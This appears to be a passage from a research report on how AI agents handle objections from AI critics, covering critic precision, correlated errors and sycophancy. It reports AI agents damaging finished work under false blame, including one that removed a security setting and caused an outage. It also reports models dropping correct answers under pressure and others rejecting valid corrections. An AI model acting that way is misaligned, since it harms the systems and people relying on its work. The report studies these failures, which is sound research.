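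Many of these apparent false alarms were valid. Farrag looked for inputs on which the "correct" programs failed, and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier check of the benchmark's labels. Removing the faulty programs and correcting other labels lowered the average rates from 10.6% to 3.7% and from 16.0% to 5.9%. The search concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low. Still, an author agent that dismisses an objection because its patch passes the tests could be treating a faulty program as correct, as happened in the benchmark.

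A mistaken objection doesn't always lead to a false reversal. When the models proposed fixes for programs still classed as correct, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program or failed to run (with a wide 95% confidence interval of 14% to 44%). The other fixes passed the tests, so applying them would probably have wasted effort but done no damage. The earlier cost rule was based on the assumption that a needless change always breaks sound work. If that happens only three times in ten, the expected loss from giving in to a mistaken objection is much lower, at least for short programs like these.

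### Why acceptance rates don't measure precision

Companies often record which objections authors acted on, but not which were valid. Developers rejected most of CodeRabbit's reviews (see the figures at the start), but authors at Beko, an appliance maker, resolved 73.8% of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). The paper warns that closing a comment thread, or even applying a suggested edit, doesn't prove that the author repaired a real fault.

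When the author is an agent, the acceptance rate also depends on how readily it gives in. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained agents on successful tasks in which a critic had checked each step. These agents resisted criticism about half as often as untrained ones. If an agent always deferred, its critic would have a perfect acceptance rate even if most of the objections were wrong.

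### Critics of tool use and office work

CAST trains critics to judge an agent's next action, such as refunding a purchase, before the agent takes it. Saeidi and colleagues ran an agent five times on each of 500 simulated shop tasks. A group of larger models then labelled each action as valid or faulty and explained why, using the correct sequence of actions where one was available. Saeidi and colleagues used these labels to train small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to judge an action using only the information the agent had at that moment.

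The researchers compared these critics with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that had instructions but no such training. Of all the actions it judged, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 46.8% as faulty and correctly let 24.0% through, so it objected to about two thirds of the correct actions. The remaining 29.2% were faulty, so even if it caught all of them, at most 38% of its objections were valid. The larger CAST critic flagged about 15% of correct actions.

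False alarms on this scale hurt the agent's performance. Without a critic, the agent Qwen3-32B completed 31.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 11.5% on all four attempts. With GPT-4.1 as its critic, these figures fell to 22.8% and 6.0%. With the larger CAST critic, single-attempt success was 30.4%, slightly lower than without a critic, but success on all four attempts rose to 19.5%. These results are a good reason to measure a critic's precision before making its objections binding.

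*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for more recent critics. The study tested verifiers, programs that check an agent's work against a list of criteria, on investment-banking work. Bankers had judged the same work on 2,464 criteria and found that it failed about a third of them. Over-rejection means marking a criterion as failed when the bankers thought the work met it, and over-acceptance is the reverse. The table converts the study's counts into percentages. Its last column estimates precision for better work that fails only 10% of its criteria, assuming the verifier's two error rates stay the same.

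| Verifier and its model | Failures caught | Met criteria rejected | Objections valid | Objections valid if 10% of criteria fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 7% | 87% | 58% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 97% | 16% | 75% | 40% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 10% | 77% | 42% |

Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol lowered Gandalf's F1 score only from 0.864 to 0.849, but Gandalf missed far fewer failures and more than doubled its over-rejections. A team that chose between the two models by F1 alone wouldn't know which kind of mistake its author agents would face.

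A critic's accuracy also depends on what it can inspect. Dücker and colleagues ran a second test on personal errands, such as scheduling, where a verifier often had to check whether the agent had actually sent a message or created an event. Gandalf, which could query the applications, wrongly rejected about 6 of the 160 criteria that the work met. Archipelago, a verifier that used the same model but worked from a snapshot of the results, wrongly rejected about 80. The two programs differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that better access can improve a critic's accuracy more than a better model can.

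### When two critics make the same mistake

Suppose a second critic also asks for a lock. The author agent should give this objection less weight if the two critics tend to make the same mistakes. The earlier critic catches 80% of faulty patches and objects to 20% of sound ones, and its objection put q at about 0.31. If the second critic is equally good and independent of the first, its objection is four times as likely when the patch is faulty as when it is sound, so q rises to 0.64. An objection from a copy that always reaches the same verdict as the first critic adds no information, so q stays at 0.31.

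Most pairs of critics fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The same algebra gives the chance that two critics both object to a sound patch:

P(both object) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the critics' false alarm rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If both rates are 20%, independent critics would both object to 4% of sound patches. A correlation of 0.39 raises that to about 10%.

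The value 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ their average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

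Choosing a critic from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, partly by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. The models' own error rates matter at least as much as the correlation, so a critic from a different family can lose its advantage if it is less accurate.

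The table applies these correlations to two objections from critics like the one above. It assumes that the correlation is the same for faulty and sound patches. It also assumes that results from judging sentences and claims carry over to code review, which nobody has shown.

| Correlation between errors | Where the value comes from | q after two objections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent critics | 0.64 |
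| 0.26 | Models from different families, Gorbett and colleagues | 0.48 |
| 0.39 | Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.43 |
| 1 | Critics that always agree | 0.31 |

Farrag's results suggest that asking the same critic again is a weak check. Farrag sampled a second answer for 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs, and the model changed its verdict in only 28. If a copy of the critic repeats 83% of its false alarms and all of its valid objections, a second objection raises q only from 0.31 to about 0.35. Some of the repeated rejections may have been right, in which case copies repeat false alarms less than 83% of the time, but the check is still weak.

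Shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

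Different models can also make the same mistake because they have the same incomplete information. Any competent critic that sees only the changed lines of the balance patch might ask for a lock, so ten such objections would be barely more evidence than one. The author agent would learn much more by asking one new critic to review the patch along with the calling function.

### Learning which informant lies

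If some critics are much more reliable than others, an author agent could learn which ones to trust. Anthropic tested a related skill in August 2026. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a simulated world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

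Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer Claude models came closer to the ideal of knowing exactly who was lying. In the route-choosing task, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

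A mistaken critic is harder to identify than this liar. The scouts gave overlapping reports on facts, but when an author agent and one critic disagree about a lock, there are no other reports to check against. Honest critics also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did, so two of them may contradict the one that is right. An agent that followed the rule "learn who lies" could then stop listening to its best critic.

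Anthropic concluded that the models know in the abstract that sources can be unreliable, but don't act on this unless prompted. Agents also have no equivalent of a reputation, because no colleague remembers them from earlier exchanges. A designer can partly make up for this by recording each critic's past performance and giving the record to the author agent.

### Keeping a critic's record

A critic's false alarm rate is hard to estimate from a small record. Suppose a critic objected to 4 of 20 patches that later proved sound. Its observed false alarm rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. In the earlier example comparing the three replies, escalating was best for rates between about 9% and 36%, so any of the three could still be best for this critic. With 20 objections to 100 sound patches, the interval narrows to roughly 13% to 29%, and escalating is the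 best reply throughout that range.

A busy company could collect 100 cases quickly, but it would need to know which patches were sound. Merged code that has caused no trouble for six months may still have a fault. The company can get clearer answers as the researchers did, by inserting bugs into working code or tracing confirmed bugs back to the changes that introduced them. It can then run a critic on those changes in an afternoon, without waiting for new disputes.

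The record also goes out of date. A new model, a different prompt or access to more of the code can change a critic's error rates, as the results for GPT-6.1-Sol and Farrag's longer request show. The record should therefore name the exact model, prompt and type of work, and the company should test the critic again when any of these changes.

An author agent that checks its work will accept the objections it can confirm, so those it still disputes will contain a higher share of mistakes than the critic's objections overall. If 65% of a critic's objections are valid, the share among the disputed ones could be much lower. The most useful record would include only objections that the author agent still disputed after checking, and show how many proved right. None of the studies above measured this.

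### What makes an objection more credible

The critic's record gives the author agent a starting estimate of how likely an objection is to be right, and the objection itself can then raise or lower that estimate. A feature makes an objection more credible only if valid objections have it more often than mistaken ones. A cited line is therefore weak evidence. CriticGPT attached every comment to a quoted passage of the answer, including those about bugs it had invented. The citation still helps by showing the author agent where to look.

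An objection is better evidence when it names a specific case, because the author agent can run that case. Farrag examined 82 rejections in which the original program and the critic's proposed fix gave different outputs on some input. In 64 of them the task allowed that input, and the task's requirements supported the fix 57 times and the original program only twice. The benchmark had labelled these programs correct. An author agent that finds an allowed input on which the two programs differ should take it very seriously, even if its own tests pass.

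A failing test is usually the strongest evidence a critic can offer, but the author agent should check what the critic tested. Farrag also had a coding agent, probably running on GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. This can show that the new version works, but not that the old one fails. The test can also be wrong. In one benchmark task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given input. The benchmark lists 4 as the answer for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

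An objection near the end of a long review is less likely to be the important one. In the study of 1,000 code changes by Yang, He and colleagues, 89% of the known bugs that agents found were among their first three comments. CriticGPT's longer critiques also contained more invented problems.

The critic of the balance patch named a type of bug but gave no example. A test that starts two payments at the same time and ends with one missing would be much stronger evidence. Even one lost payment in 1,000 runs would show that the author agent is wrong, as long as the test calls the real payment code.

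## Whether an agent can tell a wrong objection from a right one

Many objections come without a failing test, from critics with no track record. The author agent then has to judge the objection by reasoning alone, and language models used to be poor at reconsidering their own work. In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its answer without any new information. Bui cites two 2024 papers, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by Huang and colleagues and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as finding that this often made answers less accurate. A model that missed a mistake once may well miss it again, and a request to look again can imply that there is a mistake when there is none.

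Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tried several ways of getting GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reconsider 170 questions about cause and effect that it had answered wrongly. The model corrected 14.8% of them with Self-Refine, in which it criticises and rewrites its own answer, and 52.9% when asked "Are you sure?"

Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, can gain from reviewing their own work if the review is narrow. Bui had four Gemini models draft an answer to an exam question, list the claims it depended on, recheck the least certain ones, and change the answer only if they found a definite contradiction or error. Accuracy rose by between 1.0 and 5.0 percentage points, but only the smallest model's gain remained significant after Bui corrected for multiple comparisons. On command-line tasks, the success rate of the strongest model, Gemini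 4.0 Argon, fell from 45.3% to 32.8% with a similar check, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-review is therefore no longer harmful as a rule, but it isn't reliable enough to settle a dispute.

### Giving in less often is not judging better

An agent that abandons fewer correct answers may be a better judge, or it may just be more stubborn. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two with a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which describes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

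d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of valid objections that the agent gives in to, and F is the share of mistaken ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling valid objections from mistaken ones. A higher c means it is more reluctant to give in to any objection, valid or mistaken.

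Suppose one agent gives in to 80% of valid objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, is 1.68, and its c, which measures its reluctance to give in, is 0. A second agent gives in to 50% of valid objections and 5% of mistaken ones. Its d′ is almost the same, at 1.64, but its c is 0.82. It gives in to mistaken objections a quarter as often as the first agent, but it is no better at recognising them.

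Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions the models answered consistently, with simulated users arguing for a different answer. The users applied the same kinds of pressure whether they were right or wrong. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling right objections from wrong ones. More forceful wording made little difference, but when a user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five models became more willing to give in and four became worse at telling right from wrong. The sources were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so looking them up could have helped the models a lot.

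The researchers also told the models to change an answer only if a re-check or checkable evidence supported the change. This instruction is close to what a sensible designer would tell an author agent, but it mainly changed how readily the models gave in, and only one model got better at telling right objections from wrong ones.

### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

A model may trust a user on matters the user knows about, but it has no such reason to defer to other models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests whether models give in to other models too. Hussain and Nielbo asked 23 open-weight models a question, then asked it again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model dropped a correct answer for its peers' wrong one.

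| What the peers said | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most are wrong, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agree on a wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The four also express certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The four also give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

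The top row is closest to a dispute with a single critic. Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to give up. But when four peers disagreed, a model gave up even some answers it had kept against one wrong peer: 14.7% of them in general knowledge and 34.4% in hard science.

Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason, even though the reason supported a wrong answer. Models gave in most on the subjects where they were least accurate. Model size made no difference, at least between 2.4 and 70 billion active parameters.

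Hussain and Nielbo then measured what happens when the peers are right. They define a model's resistance as the share of its correct answers that it keeps when peers are wrong, and its receptivity as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when peers are right. They tested four published remedies for conformity, two of them from BenchForm, a 2025 benchmark by Weng and colleagues. The most effective was BenchForm's "Reflection" instruction, which raised resistance on general knowledge by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this tradeoff, Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own instruction, which told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could state. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

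Reasoning step by step before answering was the only remedy that improved both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only in subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on memory, reasoning made no clear difference to either. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, whereas an instruction only changes how the model weighs the evidence it already has.

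These peers were scripted, and the models had no tools and only one exchange. An author agent that can search a program for callers can check an objection better than it could with a chain of reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo expect such tools to help more, though they didn't test them. The danger is greatest in disputes that a search can't settle, such as whether a module is well designed.

### Whether it matters who objects

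In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, then added the same false claim supporting a wrong answer but attributed it to different sources. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparent expert or reference work far more often than either. They were also more likely to follow a source if told it had usually been right before. A claim presented as the output of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive.

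If a programmer connects a critic agent as a tool, its objection has no authority under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, but the agent that did the work may find it more convincing than the same words from a user.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. If the models had only been trying to please the user, they should have given in less when the user couldn't see the answer. They seem to treat the claims they are shown as evidence and give weak evidence too much weight. An agent could just as easily give too much weight to a critic's objection.

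*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) is one of the few studies that directly compare how models treat views from a user and from another AI. It used moral dilemmas, and its regression estimates suggest that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a view more weight when it came from a user than from another AI, and the most when it was presented as their own. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study can't show which source the models should have trusted. But it suggests that experiments with users may overstate how readily an author agent gives in to an ordinary peer.

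Tone can also matter. *RAudit* (2026) gave the same critique either a polite or a stern opening. The stern version raised a measure the paper calls "paranoia" from 19.3% to 28.8%, and one model was "simply intimidated into flipping its answer". Chang and Geng report that authoritative critiques did net harm to weaker models but helped stronger ones. So an orchestrator that wants an honest second opinion from a small subagent should probably ask politely.

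### A verdict and a reason

The objections "This is wrong" and "you have not considered a common cause" have very different effects. In a small test, Chang and Geng asked "Are you sure?" about 20 questions that each of six models had answered correctly. GPT-5.2 changed four of its 20 answers (20%) to wrong ones, GPT-4 Turbo changed one, and the other four models changed none. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 is about 8% to 42%.

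A later experiment used about 49 correct answers per model and varied what the challenge contained. Some challenges only told the model that its answer was incorrect. Others criticised its reasoning, for instance by pointing out a common cause that could explain a correlation. A separate model, GPT-4o, wrote these criticisms without knowing the correct answer.

| What the model received | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong answers corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: correct answers lost | GPT-5.2: wrong answers corrected | GPT-5.2: correct answers lost |
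|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| "Incorrect", without reasons | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Criticism of the reasoning | 55.9% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% |
| Criticism of the reasoning, and "incorrect" | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 kept all their correct answers when their reasoning was criticized, but each abandoned about 30% of them after an unexplained verdict. A model can check specific criticism against its reasoning and, if the reasoning is sound, find that the criticism doesn't apply. An unexplained verdict gives it nothing to check. Adding a verdict to the criticism still helped GPT-4 Turbo on balance, because it otherwise left many wrong answers unchanged, but it only made GPT-5.2's results worse.

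When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 lost none of its correct answers in the later test, compared with 20% in the earlier one. Chang and Geng warn against comparing the two runs. GPT-5.2 got 3.7% of the benchmark's questions wrong in the first run and about 99% two months later, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model behind the same name. The comparison within the later run is more useful, and GPT-4 Turbo, whose error rate stayed the same, shows the same pattern.

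A designer could apply this by having critics describe a flaw without calling the work wrong. For the balance patch, the critic might write that "another process could change the balance between the read in line 12 and the write in line 15". The author agent can test that statement, whereas "this patch is not safe to merge" mainly expresses disapproval.

### Damage to finished work

Giving in to a wrong objection can do more damage when an agent has access to a company's systems than when it is answering a quiz question. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had finished their work correctly and were then falsely accused of causing a problem. The accusation came from a manager, a teammate or a file in the project. The agent had records supporting its work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on systems it couldn't reach. The correct response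 was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

In one of the 365 tasks, an infrastructure leader blamed a correct security setting for a certificate error and told the agent to fix the problem. The agent found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections to the site. It removed the setting anyway and caused an outage.

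Of the 14 models tested, MiniMax-M2.7 damaged work most often, in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make a harmful change. Stronger models often found the evidence that supported the work but damaged it anyway. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just finished than inherited work that came with saved evidence.

Basta and colleagues had a more reassuring result in a second experiment, where models acted as customer-support agents. The rules allowed account changes only for users the system had verified. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that had readily dropped correct answers to questions. They may have held firm because they had a clear rule and a system message stating whether the user was verified, whereas Mao and colleagues had deliberately removed the deciding fact.

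In Mao and colleagues' tests, a simple rule about evidence made agents less likely to accept false blame, and an automatic check based on warning signs from the run reduced the damage by 74%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so these results don't show whether the safeguards would also stop agents from making valid corrections.

### Writing down the evidence before the objection arrives

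In Thinking-in-Bets, the method from Bui described at the start, an agent records its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads any feedback and consults the record when it replies.

The reason for writing the record early is easiest to see in the form of odds:

odds that the work is sound, after the objection = odds before it × (chance of the objection if the work is sound ÷ chance of it if the work is faulty)

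With the earlier invented figures for the balance patch, the clean search for callers raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1, and the critic's objection then lowers them to about 11 to 1. If the objection also makes the author agent disregard its search completely, the odds fall to a little over 2 to 1, and the chance that the objection is right rises from 9% to 31%. The agent has then counted the objection twice, once as evidence and once as a reason to ignore the search.

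When simulated users complained about a patch without naming a failing case, the agents' confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement in question. The strongest models' confidence fell further when the patch did meet the requirement.

To test whether it matters when an agent writes the record, Bui gave each of five Gemini models 15 sound reports and calculations and five flawed ones. A simulated user then wrongly criticised the sound drafts and correctly criticised the flawed ones. Without a record, the agents spoiled 54.7% of the sound drafts. They spoiled 45.3% when they wrote the record after reading the criticism, and 12.0% when they wrote it before. They fixed 24 of the 25 flawed drafts without a record or with a late one, and 23 with an early one. An agent that writes the record late tends to weaken it to agree with the criticism.

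The next table shows each model's results, first without the method and then with it. The last column comes from a test in which most of the user's comments were helpful hints.

| Gemini model | Sound reports spoiled | Correct exam answers lost | Final exam accuracy | Financial tasks passed after hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.3% → 6.7% | 70.2% → 14.9% | 27.6% → 44.1% | 66% → 20% |
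| 3.5 Flash | 100% → 33.3% | 66.2% → 22.5% | 32.5% → 48.8% | 74% → 50% |
| 3.6 Flash | 53.3% → 13.3% | 35.0% → 12.5% | 53.1% → 56.9% | 74% → 52% |
| 3.8 Flash | 26.7% → 0% | 20.0% → 6.2% | 58.8% → 58.8% | 74% → 42% |
| 4.0 Argon | 0% → 6.7% | 7.5% → 6.2% | 68.1% → 63.8% | 86% → 84% |

The method greatly reduced false reversals in the weaker models, which had made them most often. Argon had made few, and its exam accuracy fell.

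Bui found that simply telling agents to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, without having them write a record, had most of the same effect as the full method. In one set of patch reviews, averaged over the four Flash models, this instruction lowered false reversals from 11.4% to 1.9%, and the full method lowered them to 0.7%. The record had a clearer advantage when users reported real bugs in unfinished code. 3.5 Flash made an edit after all 11 valid reports when it used the record, which kept tested and untested parts separate, but after only five with the instruction alone.

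The method worked as intended in one session. An agent had added cookie handling to a program for web requests, and all 153 hidden tests passed. The user then wrote that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. Without a record, the agent apologised and rewrote the code, and three tests failed. When it had recorded 95% confidence in the relevant claim and the test that supported it, the agent left the code alone and asked which case was wrong.

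### When the record protects a mistake

On the financial tasks in the last column, the Flash models' first calculations were often wrong, but the models had recorded them with some confidence and kept them despite the hints. The three Flash models that Bui tested with the record written after the hint passed 66%, 72% and 78% of these tasks, compared with 20%, 50% and 42% when they wrote it beforehand. An early record makes an agent more likely to keep its claims, right or wrong, so it should help only if the agent has checked them.

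Another of Bui's experiments is closer to code review between agents. The agent finished and tested a patch, and a simulated reviewer then complained about one requirement. Hidden tests determined whether the complaint was valid.

| Gemini model | Mistaken complaints causing a false reversal | Valid complaints that led to no edit | Tasks passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% → 9.1% | 55.3% → 71.1% | 3.6% → 7.3% |
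| 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 9.4% | 0% → 11.8% | 28.2% → 33.9% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9.1% → 4.3% | 0% → 21.4% | 40.7% → 32.2% |
| 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 0% | 16.7% → 38.5% | 13.5% → 26.4% |

All four models made fewer false reversals, but they also left their work unedited after more valid complaints. Each figure is based on only 12 to 38 valid complaints. Three models still passed more tasks, partly because an edit doesn't always repair the fault.

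The earlier formula gives a rough idea of when this trade is worthwhile. With 3.5 Flash, the method prevented 7.6 false reversals per 100 mistaken complaints and caused 11.8 more missed edits per 100 valid complaints. If each missed edit is a missed correction and both errors are equally harmful, the method does more good than harm only when more than about 61% of complaints are mistaken. If a missed correction is ten times as harmful, the figure rises to about 94%. Counting every missed edit as a missed correction overstates the method's harm, but the trade still looks doubtful for a payments program.

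The method also did badly when users mixed valid and mistaken complaints while the code was unfinished. Across the four Flash models, agents completed 43.8% of tasks without a record and 27.5% when they wrote one before every reply. When Bui had them write a record only if their confidence in the current work was below 90%, they completed 36.2%.

A record meant to help an agent withstand criticism can also fail if the agent enters the criticism in it as evidence. In one session, an agent had met all six of its goals and rightly kept its work after a vague complaint. But when it updated the record, it wrote that the code needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After the next complaint, it rewrote the code and no longer met five of the six goals. An author agent facing a persistent critic runs the same risk, so it should record earlier objections separately from test results.

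Bui tested only Gemini models. It is still an inference that the method would help against agent critics, though the results of Shapira and colleagues make it plausible, since models also give too much weight to claims from sources other than users. However, most of the mistaken complaints in Bui's tests were vague, while an agent critic is more likely to name a specific fault. Under the rule, a confident author agent would then check the claim, which it should do anyway. The method may therefore help mostly when a critic gives only a verdict or repeats an objection that the author agent has already checked.

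### Agents that refuse valid corrections

Some models are hard to correct. In Chang and Geng's first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo corrected only 31.4% of its wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?" When they told it that it was incorrect and used the benchmark's notes to explain the flaw in its reasoning, it corrected 90.5%. It could recognise its mistakes, but often only after a stronger prompt than a general question.

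Claude Opus 5 was similarly hard to persuade in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. Half the suggestions were correct, so a model that could always tell which were right would have adopted 50% of them. Opus adopted too few, 21% when they came from a user and only 27% when they came from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted too many, 78% and 98% respectively. Opus rejected most suggestions from both sources, so its low rate with users makes it look much less sycophantic than Sonnet but doesn't show that it could tell which suggestions were wrong.

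Sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections may share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-weight models. The models then gave in to users less, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect, even though the prompts mentioned only users.

Overconfidence, which can grow during a discussion, also makes valid objections easier to dismiss. Bui found that agents judged a single requirement much more accurately than a whole patch, because one overlooked case is enough to make a patch fail. An author agent should therefore ask how sure it is that the patch meets a specific requirement, such as every caller taking the lock, rather than how sure it is that the patch is good.

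Even a well-founded confidence estimate is a poor basis for rejecting objections. Bui had agents keep every claim they had rated at 75% confidence or more, whatever the user said. Balanced accuracy on patch reviews fell to about 0.5 with all four models tested, no better than ignoring every objection.

On exam questions where half the hints were valid, Bui found that telling an agent to be firm worked nearly as well as Thinking-in-Bets. The most insistent instruction gave the four Flash models a balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, of 61.3% to 79.0%, compared with 63.0% to 79.0% for the full method. On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions, Thinking-in-Bets roughly halved false reversals but lowered balanced accuracy in four of the five models. It mostly made 3.5 Flash firmer, even against valid corrections. The figures imply that the model accepted about 64% of these without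 the method and 46% with it.

### Training for both

Prompts and records leave the model itself unchanged. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, instead trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to respond better to criticism. Each model answered a science question, received a comment that challenged, questioned or supported its answer, and answered again. The usual approach rewards the model if its final answer is correct. ReCrit's reward depends on both answers:

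| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |

ReCrit's reward encourages a model to look for its mistakes but slightly favours keeping the first answer when the model is unsure. Compared with keeping its first answer, the model loses 1.6 points by changing a correct answer to a wrong one and gains 1.1 by changing a wrong answer to the correct one. Assuming the model is certain that its alternative is correct if its first answer is wrong, it should change only if it estimates that the first answer has less than about a 41% chance of being correct. The threshold would be 50% if the reward depended only on the final answer.

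Xu and colleagues report changes as shares of all questions. The next table converts their averages for the larger model into approximate shares of the initially correct answers and of the initially wrong ones.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% | 5.1% | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for final answers only | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.49 |
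| Trained with ReCrit's reward | 3.6% | 15.2% | 0.56 |
| The same, with a second model choosing the final answer | 9.8% | 25.4% | 0.58 |

Before training, the model did no better than one that ignored all comments. Rewarding only final answers made it change more answers but no better at choosing which to change. ReCrit's reward improved both. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, no instruction did so without step-by-step reasoning.

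The full system then has a second model, of the same size, read the candidate answers and settle on one. This step corrected many more wrong answers but also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. On all three sets of questions, and with both sizes of model, the full system lost more correct answers this way than the untrained model did. It still did better overall because it corrected many more answers than it lost. The version without the second model may be better for work where abandoning a correct answer would do serious harm.

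The comments in ReCrit were templates that contained no scientific information, so the models could learn when to recheck an answer but not how to judge whether a critic's argument is sound. Another agent's objection usually contains an argument, and an author agent needs practice with both good and bad arguments. Code review could supply valid objections to bugs inserted into working programs, and mistaken objections that critics raise about correct programs. Training on only one kind would probably make the agent give in too often or too rarely. This may have happened in CAST, where the trained agents became more willing to give in.

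## Whether argument between agents leads to the right answer

When one exchange doesn't settle a dispute, the author agent and its critic can keep arguing. Much of the research on longer arguments uses multi-agent debate, usually on quiz or exam questions. Researchers can mark the answers to these questions, but the agents usually can't run a test or look anything up.

### The standard procedure and the early hopes

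Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version of multiagent debate that many later studies copy. They hoped that agents would catch one another's mistakes. Each agent first answers alone and explains its reasoning. It then receives the other agents' responses as advice and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. On six sets of problems, debate was more accurate than a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer.

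A group of agents can be more accurate than one agent even if none of them reads the others' answers. If each of five agents is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. To find out whether arguing helps, researchers therefore have to compare the result of the debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers.

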